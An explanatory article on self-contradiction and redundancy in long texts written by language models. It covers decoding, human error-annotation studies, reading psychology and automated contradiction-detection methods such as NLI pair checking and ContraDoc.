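# Self-contradiction and repetition as signs of quality in long texts written by language models

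## Contradiction, repetition and how a language model writes a long text

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Its sentences are usually grammatical and natural, but long texts can have two faults that can't be seen in any single sentence. One is self-contradiction, as when a character has one name on the second page of a story and another on the tenth. The other is redundancy, where the text repeats what it has already said, in the same or different words, without adding anything.

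Contradiction and repetition are convenient signs of quality because a reader can often spot them without knowing anything beyond the text. Some researchers also treat contradiction as evidence about the model, reasoning that a program that writes conflicting sentences must be internally inconsistent. What we can infer from these faults about a text, and about the model that wrote it, depends partly on how a model produces text.

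### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, called the context, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. The probability of coming next is 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

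A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one token. That token joins the context, the model computes new probabilities for the next one, and this repeats until decoding picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The same model can therefore write quite different texts under different decoding settings.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context always leads to the same text. Jurafsky and Martin describe the result as generic and often repetitive. Pure random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so "that" would come up about once in twelve draws. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them unsuitable at any given point. Each unsuitable token has a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that sampling sometimes picks one and produces a strange sentence.

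Temperature is a setting between these extremes. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. Values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and values near 0 approximate greedy decoding. Values above 1 flatten the distribution.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, which removes the unlikely candidates altogether. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws from the set. With p = 0.9 in the four-word example, "all" and "the" reach only 0.77. Adding "your" brings the total to 0.92, so the decoder keeps these three words and drops "that".

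| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 10 | Top-p 0.9 (temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0 |

Top-p sampling keeps more tokens when the probabilities are spread out and fewer when one or two tokens dominate, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains. Top-k sampling, a related method, keeps the same number at every step. Holtzman and colleagues objected that a small k produces bland text when many continuations are reasonable, while a large k admits unsuitable tokens when only a few are.

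Because each chosen token becomes context for the next, a poor choice affects everything after it. Holtzman and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Under pure sampling, its output was less predictable to the model than human writing was. They attributed this to unlikely tokens, which had created a context from which the model could hardly return to normal text. The basic cycle has no step for revising an earlier token, but some writing systems add one. For example, *ConWriter* (2026), a system for long stories, adds a memory, checks and repairs to the model.

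### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token of a text under a model. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In base-2 logarithms, their surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the cross-entropy is the average, 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to that power, 2² = 4. This means the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Raschka uses natural logarithms, which give surprises of about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 and an average of 1.39, but the perplexity is the same, e^1.39 ≈ 4.

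Researchers can use cross-entropy to evaluate a model by computing it on text that people wrote, where a lower value means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this use in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common yardstick for AI developers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that models that split text into tokens differently are hard to compare exactly. When researchers compute cross-entropy on text that a model generated, it describes that text. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) used it this way, adjusting the decoder during generation to avoid both repetition and incoherence.

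A contradiction may barely change either number. A token with a probability of about one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits, which adds 0.001 bits to the average over a story of 10,000 tokens. This is true even if the token contradicts the heroine's birthday as stated earlier in the story.

### The two faults in one passage

The following passage is invented. Each of its sentences would pass without comment alone.

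1. The Harrow Street library opened in 1931 and has never closed for more than a day.
2. Its reading room holds forty desks, each with a brass lamp.
3. Students come early to get a seat by the window.
4. After the flood of 1978, the library stayed shut for six weeks.
5. Its reading room holds forty desks, each with a brass lamp.
6. To sit next to the window, students arrive early.

Sentences 1 and 4 form a self-contradiction, which is a pair of statements in one generated text that cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. Sentence 5 is a verbatim repetition of sentence 2. In the extreme case, verbatim repetition becomes a loop that runs until the length limit. Sentence 6 is a semantic repetition of sentence 3, because it expresses the same idea in different words. A program that counts recurring word sequences would easily catch sentence 5 but could miss sentence 6. Semantic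 repetition can also occur within a single sentence, as in "poor service or service that is bad", an example from *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021). The paper includes both self-contradiction and repetition in its list of error types.

Repetition is a fault only when it is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing. Pronouns and conjunctions have to recur, and a refrain or a reminder after forty pages may be useful. Deciding whether a repetition adds anything takes some judgment.

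The definition of self-contradiction also requires that the two statements concern the same thing. This condition is well known from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 sentence pairs with these labels. In one pair, the premise describes a soccer game with several male players, which entails that some men are playing a sport. They also discuss a pair in which one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. These sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. To reduce this ambiguity, Bowman and colleagues had people write sentences about a single scene, taken from a photo caption.

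Long documents offer no such help. If the Harrow Street passage had mentioned a second library just before sentence 4, "the library" might refer to that one, and the contradiction would disappear. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) handles such cases with a fourth label, "ambiguous reference", for pairs whose relation could change once it is clear what the words refer to.

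NLI also applies to redundancy, because a sentence adds no new information if the earlier text already entails it. Sentences 3 and 6 entail each other, so sentence 6 is redundant.

### Why length makes both faults harder to avoid

Any sentence in a text can contradict or repeat any other, so a text of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which this could happen. The Harrow Street passage has 15 pairs, three of which contain a contradiction or repetition. For *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. At 20 words per sentence, a 10,000-word story would have 500 sentences and 124,750 pairs. Counting pairs also misses some possible conflicts, because three statements can be inconsistent together even when no two of them conflict: Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Ana.

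The number of sentence pairs grows with the square of the length, but the number of errors need not grow as fast, because most pairs have little to do with each other. Li and colleagues found that error counts rose roughly in proportion to length. They also report Consistency Error Density (CED), the number of detected consistency errors per 10,000 words, averaged over texts. In tests with *ConWriter*, some models had a lower CED at a length of 12K than at 3K. The paper cautions that this comparison rests on a limited subset of stories, and that a few errors raise the rate less in a longer text.

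Training works on a much smaller unit, the token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token at each position of a human-written text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Each prediction is based on the true preceding text, even if the model's earlier predictions were wrong, a practice known as teacher forcing. At this stage, therefore, the model is not trained to continue from its own mistakes, and no part of the penalty compares sentence 4 with sentence 1.

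Pretraining still favors consistency indirectly. Sentence 1 is part of the context when the model predicts sentence 4, and human authors mostly keep their facts straight. A good predictor should therefore give "six weeks" a low probability after "never closed for more than a day". But this lowers average cross-entropy only slightly, because it affects only a handful of tokens.

Preference alignment, a later training stage, works with more than one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin describe each training example as a context with two possible continuations, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, usually by people. Training then makes the accepted kind more likely. The mark applies to the whole continuation, so it doesn't directly show which two sentences contradicted each other.

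### Fluency, coherence and two kinds of consistency

Fluency is how grammatical and natural each sentence of a text is. Coherence is how well the text's parts connect and advance a common subject. The instructions for human raters in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) make much the same distinction, linking fluency to grammar and coherence to a consistent thread.

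Scores with the same name may measure different things in different studies. One definition of fluency in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) requires sentences to be "non-repetitive", so a low fluency score could mean either bad grammar or redundancy. *CoheSentia* (2023), a collection of 500 generated paragraphs with human ratings, counts logical consistency as part of coherence.

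Document consistency, the absence of conflicting statements within one text, is best treated separately from fluency and coherence. The Harrow Street passage is fluent and, since every sentence concerns the library, fairly coherent, but it is inconsistent. Deleting sentence 4 would make it consistent but no less redundant. A text that repeats one sentence for ten pages is perfectly consistent, as long as that sentence doesn't contradict itself.

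Model consistency is a model's tendency to give compatible statements on the same matter whenever it is asked. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) tested for it by taking a sentence from a generated text and having the same model write an alternative from the same context. In one example, the first sentence said that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and the alternative put his birth in 1960. A user would normally see only one of these sentences, so the text could be free of contradictions even though the model had given incompatible answers.

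Two contradictory sentences cannot both be true, so at least one is false. Both were false in 63.1% of the ChatGPT contradictions that Mündler and colleagues examined in 2023.

This reasoning does not apply to invented details in fiction, because there are no outside facts about them. In one of the generated stories that Li and colleagues collected, a receptionist opens the file of a patient named Michael Johnson, but the name on his identity card is Robert Wilson. The patient exists only in the text, so nobody can look up his right name, and the model could call him something else in a new story without making an error. The error here is that the model contradicted what the story had already established. A model could do this even if it gave the same answer every time someone asked when William Freeman was born.

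## What readers mark as wrong in machine-written text

To find out how often texts contradict or repeat themselves, researchers can ask people to mark the errors. The results depend on the readers as well as the texts, because people miss real errors and mark sentences that have none. In 2021, Dou and colleagues measured both tendencies with a method they call Scarecrow. The models they tested are now outdated, but the limits of their readers still matter to anyone who relies on people to judge a text.

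### The Scarecrow study

Dou and colleagues had four models continue the opening sentences of news articles from January 2020. GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 are general models with 117 million, 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Grover is as large as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news articles. For comparison, the study also included the human-written continuations from the original articles. Each text was a single paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens, and the readers did not know whether a person or a model had written it.

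The readers were crowd workers who scored at least 90 out of 100 on a training test. For each problem, they selected the smallest stretch of text that contained it, chose an error type, rated its severity and explained what was wrong. For a redundancy or a self-contradiction, they also marked the earlier words the text repeated or contradicted. Ten workers read each paragraph. This produced about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs, with more than 41,000 marked passages.

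Workers could choose from ten types of problem:

- Language errors: grammar and usage, off-prompt, redundant, self-contradiction, incoherent
- Factual errors: bad math, encyclopedic (a false statement that one could look up), commonsense
- Reader issues: needs Google, technical jargon

The two reader issues, which are not necessarily errors, are claims that a reader would have to look up and terms that only a specialist would know.

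In one of the training examples for self-contradiction, the Mall of America will lay off and furlough hundreds of employees but has no plans to restrict working hours. Workers mark a conflict with the opening sentence, which is the prompt, as off-prompt instead. For example, if the prompt reports record economic growth in China and the model continues with a 10% fall, the error isn't included in the self-contradiction count. Workers use "incoherent" for confusing text that fits no other type.

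### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The main measure was the average share of a paragraph's tokens that readers marked with each type of error. Incoherence and commonsense errors decreased as models got larger, but self-contradiction and redundancy changed less regularly.

Readers marked fewer self-contradictions in GPT-2 Small's text than in text from most or all of the other models. Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was so incoherent and so far off the prompt that it seldom contained a clear point to contradict later. In one sample, readers' marks for these two problems covered the entire paragraph. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible. A text can have a low count because it is consistent or because it hardly asserts anything.

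Readers marked about as many repetitive passages in GPT-3's text as in the smaller models' text, but GPT-3's repetitions covered more tokens. GPT-2 Small repeated words, as in "starting to start", while GPT-3 was more likely to stay on one topic and rephrase it. In one example, GPT-3 advised readers to think about the task and not about their productivity, then not to think about how they could be more productive, then to think about how to be productive right now. The last two pieces of advice contradict each other if one ignores "right now", so a passage that keeps rephrasing an idea can also come close to contradicting itself.

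The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs from the annotated set. On average, a sample had about 115 marks for redundancy and 61 for self-contradiction. Ten workers had read each paragraph, so each reading produced an average of 0.23 marks for redundancy and 0.12 for self-contradiction. The totals varied by about a fifth from sample to sample.

These comparisons used the same decoding settings for every model. The researchers also tried other settings on GPT-3, and with the best of them its paragraphs had about as many marked errors as the human-written ones. One researcher then checked 160 of these marks, ten for each of the eight error types from each source. After adjusting for how common each type was, Dou and colleagues estimated that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9% in the news articles. By this estimate, GPT-3 had made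 several times as many real errors.

This estimate is rough because a single checker reviewed ten marks per type, but there is good reason to expect the pattern. People looking for errors will mark some harmless passages in any text, and these make up a larger share of all marks when there are fewer real errors. Models now write much better than GPT-3 did, so the same method would probably produce an even larger share of false marks on their text.

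### How much a single reader catches

Dou and colleagues compared each reader's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. Precision is the share of one reader's marked tokens that at least one of the nine also marked with the same error type. Recall is the share of the nine readers' marked tokens that the one reader also marked. The last column below gives a simpler measure, the share of tokens marked with an error type that at least two readers marked with that type.

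| Error type | Precision of one reader | Recall of one reader | At least two readers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.88 | 0.35 | 38% |
| Off-prompt | 0.88 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Incoherent | 0.69 | 0.15 | 49% |
| Self-contradiction | 0.51 | 0.09 | 26% |
| Commonsense | 0.17 | 0.02 | 20% |

When one of the ten readers marked a redundancy, at least one other nearly always agreed, but a single reader found only about a third of the redundancies that the other nine found. When a reader marked a self-contradiction, another agreed about half the time, and a single reader found less than a tenth of those the others found.

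A precision near 0.51 could arise even if every marked contradiction were real. Suppose each reader had an independent 9% chance of noticing any given contradiction. The chance that at least one of nine other readers noticed it would be 1 − 0.91⁹, or about 0.57. A mark that nobody shares may be a false alarm or a real contradiction that everyone else missed, and the scores don't show which. Readers also count as disagreeing if they notice the same conflict but highlight different words or choose different error types.

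If most of the marks were right, a single reader would undercount contradictions far more than redundancies. A reader who catches 35% of redundancies and 9% of contradictions would find almost four times as many redundancies as contradictions in a text that has equal numbers of both.

The workers' explanations suggest that the difference is so large because readers can often recognize repetition from the words alone, but to see a contradiction they must work out that two statements cannot both be true. Explanations for redundancy were short, such as "This was already stated," while those for contradictions had to spell out the conflict. One worker wrote that villagers had rescued a girl named Rinku from her house, although earlier in the text they had found her near a tea stall.

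Readers marked all of these errors within single paragraphs. Dou and colleagues chose that length partly because they expected crowd workers to find longer texts hard to assess. Conflicting statements were therefore at most a few sentences apart, and readers could look back at both.

### Why readers miss contradictions

Psychologists had studied this difficulty long before language models. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 students short texts on the Black Death, inflation and media politics. They told the students that some texts contradicted themselves and asked them to find the contradictions. Each contradiction was between the last two sentences of a text.

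Half of the students read single paragraphs, while the rest read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The researchers also varied how the last sentence presented the conflicting information. According to the second-to-last sentence of the text on the Black Death, landlords had far fewer serfs. One version of the last sentence presents an increase in the number of serfs as a known fact that explains how they won their freedom. The other begins with the death of many nobles, describes the end of the feudal bond and then concludes, as if this were new information, that more workers were available.

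| Students who missed the contradiction | Presented as known | Presented as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 5 of 47 | 15 of 47 |
| Three paragraphs | 17 of 47 | 29 of 47 |

Two extra paragraphs raised the number of misses considerably, even though they contained neither of the conflicting statements. Most students who missed a contradiction believed they had understood the text. In the group with 29 misses, 24 of those students had rated their understanding 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. Students also reported contradictions in texts that had none, at a rate of 0.17 for one-paragraph texts and 0.30 for three-paragraph texts.

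Glenberg and colleagues explain missed contradictions by how people connect sentences. A reader looks for something earlier in the text to which the current sentence can attach, and a longer text offers more places to attach it without exposing the conflict. When a sentence presents something as already known, the reader looks for a match and may notice there is none, but when it presents something as new, the reader adds it without looking for a match. Readers also assume they understand a text until something interrupts them, such as an unfamiliar term. On this account, contradictions could be easier to miss in a fluent text because it contains few interruptions. However, the experiment did not vary fluency, and the researchers note that students preparing for an essay examination might have read more thoroughly.

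Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people brief paragraphs with contradictory statements, and many failed to notice the contradictions. In a later recall test, those readers often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or they explained the contradiction away. The researchers reproduced the results in a computer model of reading comprehension. In this model, readers normally give more weight to important statements, but those who miss a contradiction give them too much. They hold on to their overall interpretation of the text, or to their prior beliefs, at the expense of what the text says.

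Readers can miss a contradiction even when they remember the information needed to spot it. In *Text validation*, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023) found that people read more slowly when a sentence conflicted with earlier text. Yet other readers, asked to judge whether such sentences were consistent, overlooked almost half of the conflicts. In a third experiment, the researchers turned the same sentences into explicit questions. Readers were then about as accurate on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones, which suggests that they already had the necessary information. Asking readers a specific question may therefore reveal conflicts that they would miss if told only to look for problems.

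*Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) used a similar task with stories of about 16 sentences. In one story, two friends in a park watch some men playing a card game. After a passage about something else, one friend wants to go back to the chess game. Participants judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In the first experiment, 180 participants correctly judged 96% of the target sentences that fitted the story, but only 57% of those that conflicted with it. Adding a picture of the card game made no significant difference. Across three experiments, participants overlooked at least 40% of the inconsistencies.

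These miss rates are much lower than the 91% implied by Scarecrow's recall for self-contradiction, but the tasks are hard to compare. Frick and Schüler asked about one sentence at a time and knew which sentences conflicted. Scarecrow's workers had to find the passage themselves, choose among ten types and highlight the same words as somebody else. Neither result shows how often people miss contradictions in general. Both come from texts that take about a minute to read, far less than a chapter or a long report.

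### What copy editors call slop

Scarecrow's workers marked individual errors but did not give an overall verdict. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked for both. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that appears to come from an AI. The researchers asked 19 people working in fields such as writing, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define it, and sorted the answers into three themes with seven categories:

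- Information utility: density, relevance
- Information quality: factuality, bias
- Style quality: structure, coherence, tone

Relevance came up most often, in nine of the 19 answers. Seven mentioned repetition and six mentioned coherence. The final scheme groups repetition with formulaic writing under "structure", and inconsistencies in an argument or story with poor organization under "coherence".

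Three professional copy editors, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, then applied the categories. They read news articles averaging 871 words and answers to search questions averaging 55 words. People wrote some of the articles, and models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. The editors decided whether each text was slop, then marked passages in it. Each editor read 71 articles and 41 answers, including 45 articles and ten answers that all three read.

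The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Shaib and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. They agreed more about where the problems were, with average overlaps between their marked passages of 0.64 to 0.80, regardless of category. But one editor marked 12.6 passages per article and another only 3.7.

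Readers' agreement on the categories depends on the statistic used. Coherence was fairly reliable under Gwet's AC1 (0.51) and structure was not (0.15), but the two were about equally poor under kappa (0.11 and 0.13). AC1 handles rare labels better than kappa does.

Shaib and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to see which problems went with a verdict of slop. Across all the texts, marks in each of the seven categories made the verdict more likely, and relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors. In news articles, coherence was a significant predictor and structure was not. In the short answers, structure and factuality were the strongest predictors. Repetition seems to have mattered more in a 55-word answer than in an article, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of formulaic writing. It also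 cannot separate the effect of contradiction from that of badly ordered paragraphs.

Some of the correlation between marks and verdicts may also come from the order of the task. The editors decided whether an article was slop before marking anything, and were instructed to highlight passages if they said yes. They could mark passages in other texts too, but had more reason to look for problems in an article they had just called slop.

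Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to three AI models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The models were less strict than the editors, labelling only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about a third for the editors. The models' kappa scores against the editors were close to zero, but so were the editors' scores against one another, so poor agreement alone is weak evidence that the models were worse judges.

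*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), a later study of redundancy, found a similar gap between people and models. It examined the qualifications that models add when they rewrite academic text, which were mostly redundant. Four human readers found the more heavily qualified rewrites by GPT-6 Astra harder to read and less coherent, although they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. Two AI reviewers preferred the more heavily qualified versions and gave lower scores when the researchers removed only the qualifications. The versions shown to the human readers also differed in other ways, so the added redundancy may not fully explain those readers' ratings.

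People who try to identify AI writing often point to features that are easier to see. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collected the labels they use, which include "repeated words", em dashes, curly quotation marks, title case and particular vocabulary. These labels explain why somebody suspects an AI but don't establish whether the text is good. *Science or Slop?* (2026) comes closer to the definition of redundancy as repetition that adds nothing. It lists "macro redundancy" among six patterns in AI-generated scientific papers. Under its repair instructions, a writer who finds a recycled sentence must add something the section needs or delete the sentence, and may not paraphrase it to disguise the repetition.

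### Readers of long texts

An article of 871 words is short compared with what models can now write. There is little evidence about how readers judge whole books, partly because few studies ask anyone to read one. Researchers generated books averaging 49,000 words for *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) and had people rate five randomly chosen passages from each, then answer five questions about the book. Coherence ratings averaged above 4 out of 5. Agreement between the raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this to the subjective task and to the length of the books, which made the story hard to follow.

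Readers who see only a sample will also miss almost all contradictions between distant parts of a book. If the five passages had 1,000 words each, they would cover about a tenth of the book, and two conflicting statements at random places would both fall within the sample only about 1% of the time. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), which used the same design for books in several languages, reports 4.45 for coherence, 4.15 for fluency and 3.73 for engagement. These ratings show that the passages read well, but they are weak evidence about whether the books are consistent.

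Judgments of complete novels are only beginning to appear. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes preliminary results from one such project, in which the same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on how people accessed it, what they asked for and how they organized the work. Readers' opinions of one generated novel may therefore not apply to another by the same model.

Self-contradiction and repetition also overlap with coherence and fluency in judgments of whole books. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) sorted the criteria found in reviews into broader groups, placing repetition under fluency and consistency under plot coherence.

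Annotators have given closer reading to the research reports that AI systems write after searching many sources. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators compared pairs of reports and had to read both in full before judging them. Their instructions listed contradictions between sections and repeated content as faults, and warned them not to reward padding. To limit fatigue, the researchers capped the work at 30 pairs a day and four hours without a break. These rules address several causes of careless judgment, but the experiments on reading suggest that even people looking for contradictions will miss many.

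*ReportLogic* (2026) examined failed reports in detail and found that the most damaging problems included contradictions between sections and missing links between arguments, but not errors of surface fluency. One report about a career decision listed the risks, then turned to the long-term benefits without weighing the two against each other. Phrases such as "therefore, in the long run" made the transition sound logical, although nothing in the text supported it. A reader who checked only whether each paragraph followed smoothly from the last could easily have accepted the transition.

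Even motivated subject experts can misjudge many claims in a long report. For *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in AI-written research reports. Each had published research in the field and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. They also knew that hidden tests would affect their pay. Their accuracy on the claims with known answers reached what the paper calls a "60% ceiling". They were checking facts against outside evidence, which is a different task from comparing two parts of one text. Scarecrow made up for the weakness of single readers by using ten per paragraph, but *DeepFact* describes using several experts per report as impractical because expertise is so fragmented.

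## How contradictions inside a document are detected and counted

Because people miss so many contradictions, researchers often use programs to find them. A program can compare sentences in pairs, or a language model can read the whole text in a single prompt. Staged pipelines combine the two by first narrowing down what to compare, then examining it closely. All of these methods check only statements in the document itself, unlike the test in which Mündler and colleagues had a model write the same sentence twice.

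Precision and recall are calculated here against the real contradictions in the text, whereas the Scarecrow study calculated them against other readers' marks.

### Comparing sentences two at a time

An NLI model takes two sentences and gives a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. To search a document, a program splits it into sentences, runs the model on every pair and reports the pairs whose probability of contradiction passes a threshold. This shows the reader exactly which sentences to check.

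Checking every pair of sentences in a long text produces many false alarms because there are so many pairs. A text of 400 sentences, or about 8,000 words, has 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the pairs that don't contradict each other, it will produce about 800 false alarms. If the text also has five real contradictions and the model finds them all, only five of its roughly 800 reports will be correct, a precision of about 0.6%.

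| Harmless pairs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision if all five contradictions are found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 798 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 39% |

Detecting contradictions has a base-rate problem because they are so rare among the pairs that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real detections. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but also misses some real contradictions.

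In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested the method on 414 short stories averaging 731 words. Half were unedited human-written stories, and the other half contained a planted continuity error, meaning a contradiction of something the story had established. Their natural language inference (NLI) model had reached 91% accuracy on a standard set of sentence pairs. A detector earned a point for reporting no error in a clean story, or for both reporting and locating the error in a flawed one. The NLI model averaged 0.04, while a program that always reported "no error" would have averaged 0.50. Because half the stories were clean, the model can have cleared at most about 8% of them. On longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, it scored 0.00.

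Ahuja and colleagues explain that sentences that are consistent in context can seem to contradict each other when read alone. For example, "the gate was locked" and "the gate stood open" seem contradictory unless the reader knows that a guard came by in between.

NLI models also miss real conflicts. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in workplace policies and contracts, used an NLI model as a baseline. On the contracts, the model found 212 of 409 known contradictions and raised 664 false alarms. A larger model trained on more varied data did barely better. The NLI model missed almost all conflicts over deadlines or over who has the final say, because they depend on the surrounding text.

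### One prompt over the whole document

The simplest way to detect contradictions with a language model is to give it the entire document and ask whether the document contradicts itself, preferably with quotations to support the answer. The model can then read each statement in context, and nobody has to list pairs of statements for it to check. However, there is no way to know which statements it compared.

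The standard test for this approach is ContraDoc (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), which has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 without any. They are news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts of 100 to 2,200 tokens. To make a contradictory document, GPT-4 picked statements from a real text and wrote sentences that conflicted with them. The researchers inserted one of these sentences or replaced the original statement with it, and kept the result only if it still read smoothly according to two automatic measures. Two people then checked that the document contradicted itself.

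Li, Raheja and Kumar questioned four models in three ways. GPT-4, the best of them, gave very different results depending on the question:

- Asked only for a yes or no, it recognized 8% of the contradictory documents. When it did answer yes, it was right 97% of the time.
- Asked for a yes or no with quotations, it recognized 39% and quoted the planted sentence in nearly all of those cases.
- Told that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, it included the planted one 70% of the time.

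GPT-4 could therefore locate many contradictions that it didn't report when asked only for a yes or no. Llama 2, by contrast, reported contradictions in almost every document. When it also had to supply quotations, it answered yes for 95% of the contradictory documents and nearly all of those without contradictions, and its quotations were rarely correct.

On a subset of 150 documents, half of them contradictory, human readers correctly identified 27% of the planted contradictions and GPT-4 identified 35%. GPT-4 did best on numbers and direct negations, and worst on emotions, as when a rescue team searches for a boy "worriedly" in one sentence and "happily" in another. It also found contradictions between distant sentences more often than those within a single sentence. The researchers attribute this surprising result to the kinds of contradiction that happened to occur at each distance.

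These models are now outdated, but the dataset is still in use. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes ContraDoc documents with a one-line instruction to decide whether the text contradicts itself.

### Checking the evidence as well as the answer

In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored a model's quotations separately from its yes-or-no answer, because a correct "yes" is of little use if the model quotes the wrong sentences. An evidence hit requires the model to quote every planted sentence. Evidence recall gives partial credit for quoting some of them. Evidence precision is the share of quoted sentences that were planted, so quoting other sentences lowers it.

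ContraDoc understates models' evidence precision. Models are prompted to quote the sentences that contradict each other, but only the planted sentence counts as correct. A model that quotes exactly the two conflicting sentences therefore gets a precision of 0.5.

Tan and colleagues also proposed a method called redact-and-retry. If a model reports a contradiction, the program deletes the sentences the model quoted and prompts it again with the remaining text. This repeats until the model reports no contradiction. The program then pools all the quoted sentences, and the model can filter them but must keep at least one.

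The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, both released in 2024. They also joined pairs of contradictory documents, so each new document had two planted sentences. The results for GPT-4o are below.

| Method | Found the planted sentence | Evidence precision | Sentences quoted | Found both of two planted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 54% | 0.27 | 2.1 | 0% |
| Redact-and-retry | 63% | 0.20 | 6.4 | 35% |
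| Redact-and-retry with filter | 57% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 5% |

The last column matters most for counting. With one prompt, GPT-4o found one of the two planted sentences in about 70% of the joined documents but never found both. It seems to have stopped after finding one. A count based on a single answer could therefore be far too low for a text with many contradictions. Repeating the question helped considerably, but the filter then discarded about a third of the correct sentences.

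None of this solved the problem of false alarms. GPT-4o reported a contradiction in 40% of the clean documents, and redact-and-retry doesn't change that figure because it keeps the model's first yes-or-no answer.

False alarms were even more of a problem in *CLASH*. It gave newer models, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, one policy document at a time and told them to identify every self-contradiction in it. Recall stayed above 90%, but precision was below 14%, with seven or eight false reports for every correct one. On ContraDoc's yes-or-no question, GPT-4 had tended to miss contradictions instead. The instructions differed as well as the models and documents, and asking a model for every contradiction encourages it to report doubtful ones.

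### Narrowing the search in stages

A staged pipeline discards most of the pairs with steps that take little compute, then examines the rest more carefully. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) describes one for legal documents. For each sentence, a search program finds the five others closest in meaning, so a text of 400 sentences produces at most 2,000 pairs instead of 79,800. An NLI model then labels these pairs. Pairs with a contradiction label or an uncertain result go to GPT-4o, which decides whether both statements could be true. The program combines the two verdicts, giving more weight to the more confident model, and people check what remains.

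At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 2,000 pairs would give 20 false alarms instead of 800. The actual rate would probably be higher, because sentences on the same subject are easier to mistake for contradictions than unrelated ones.

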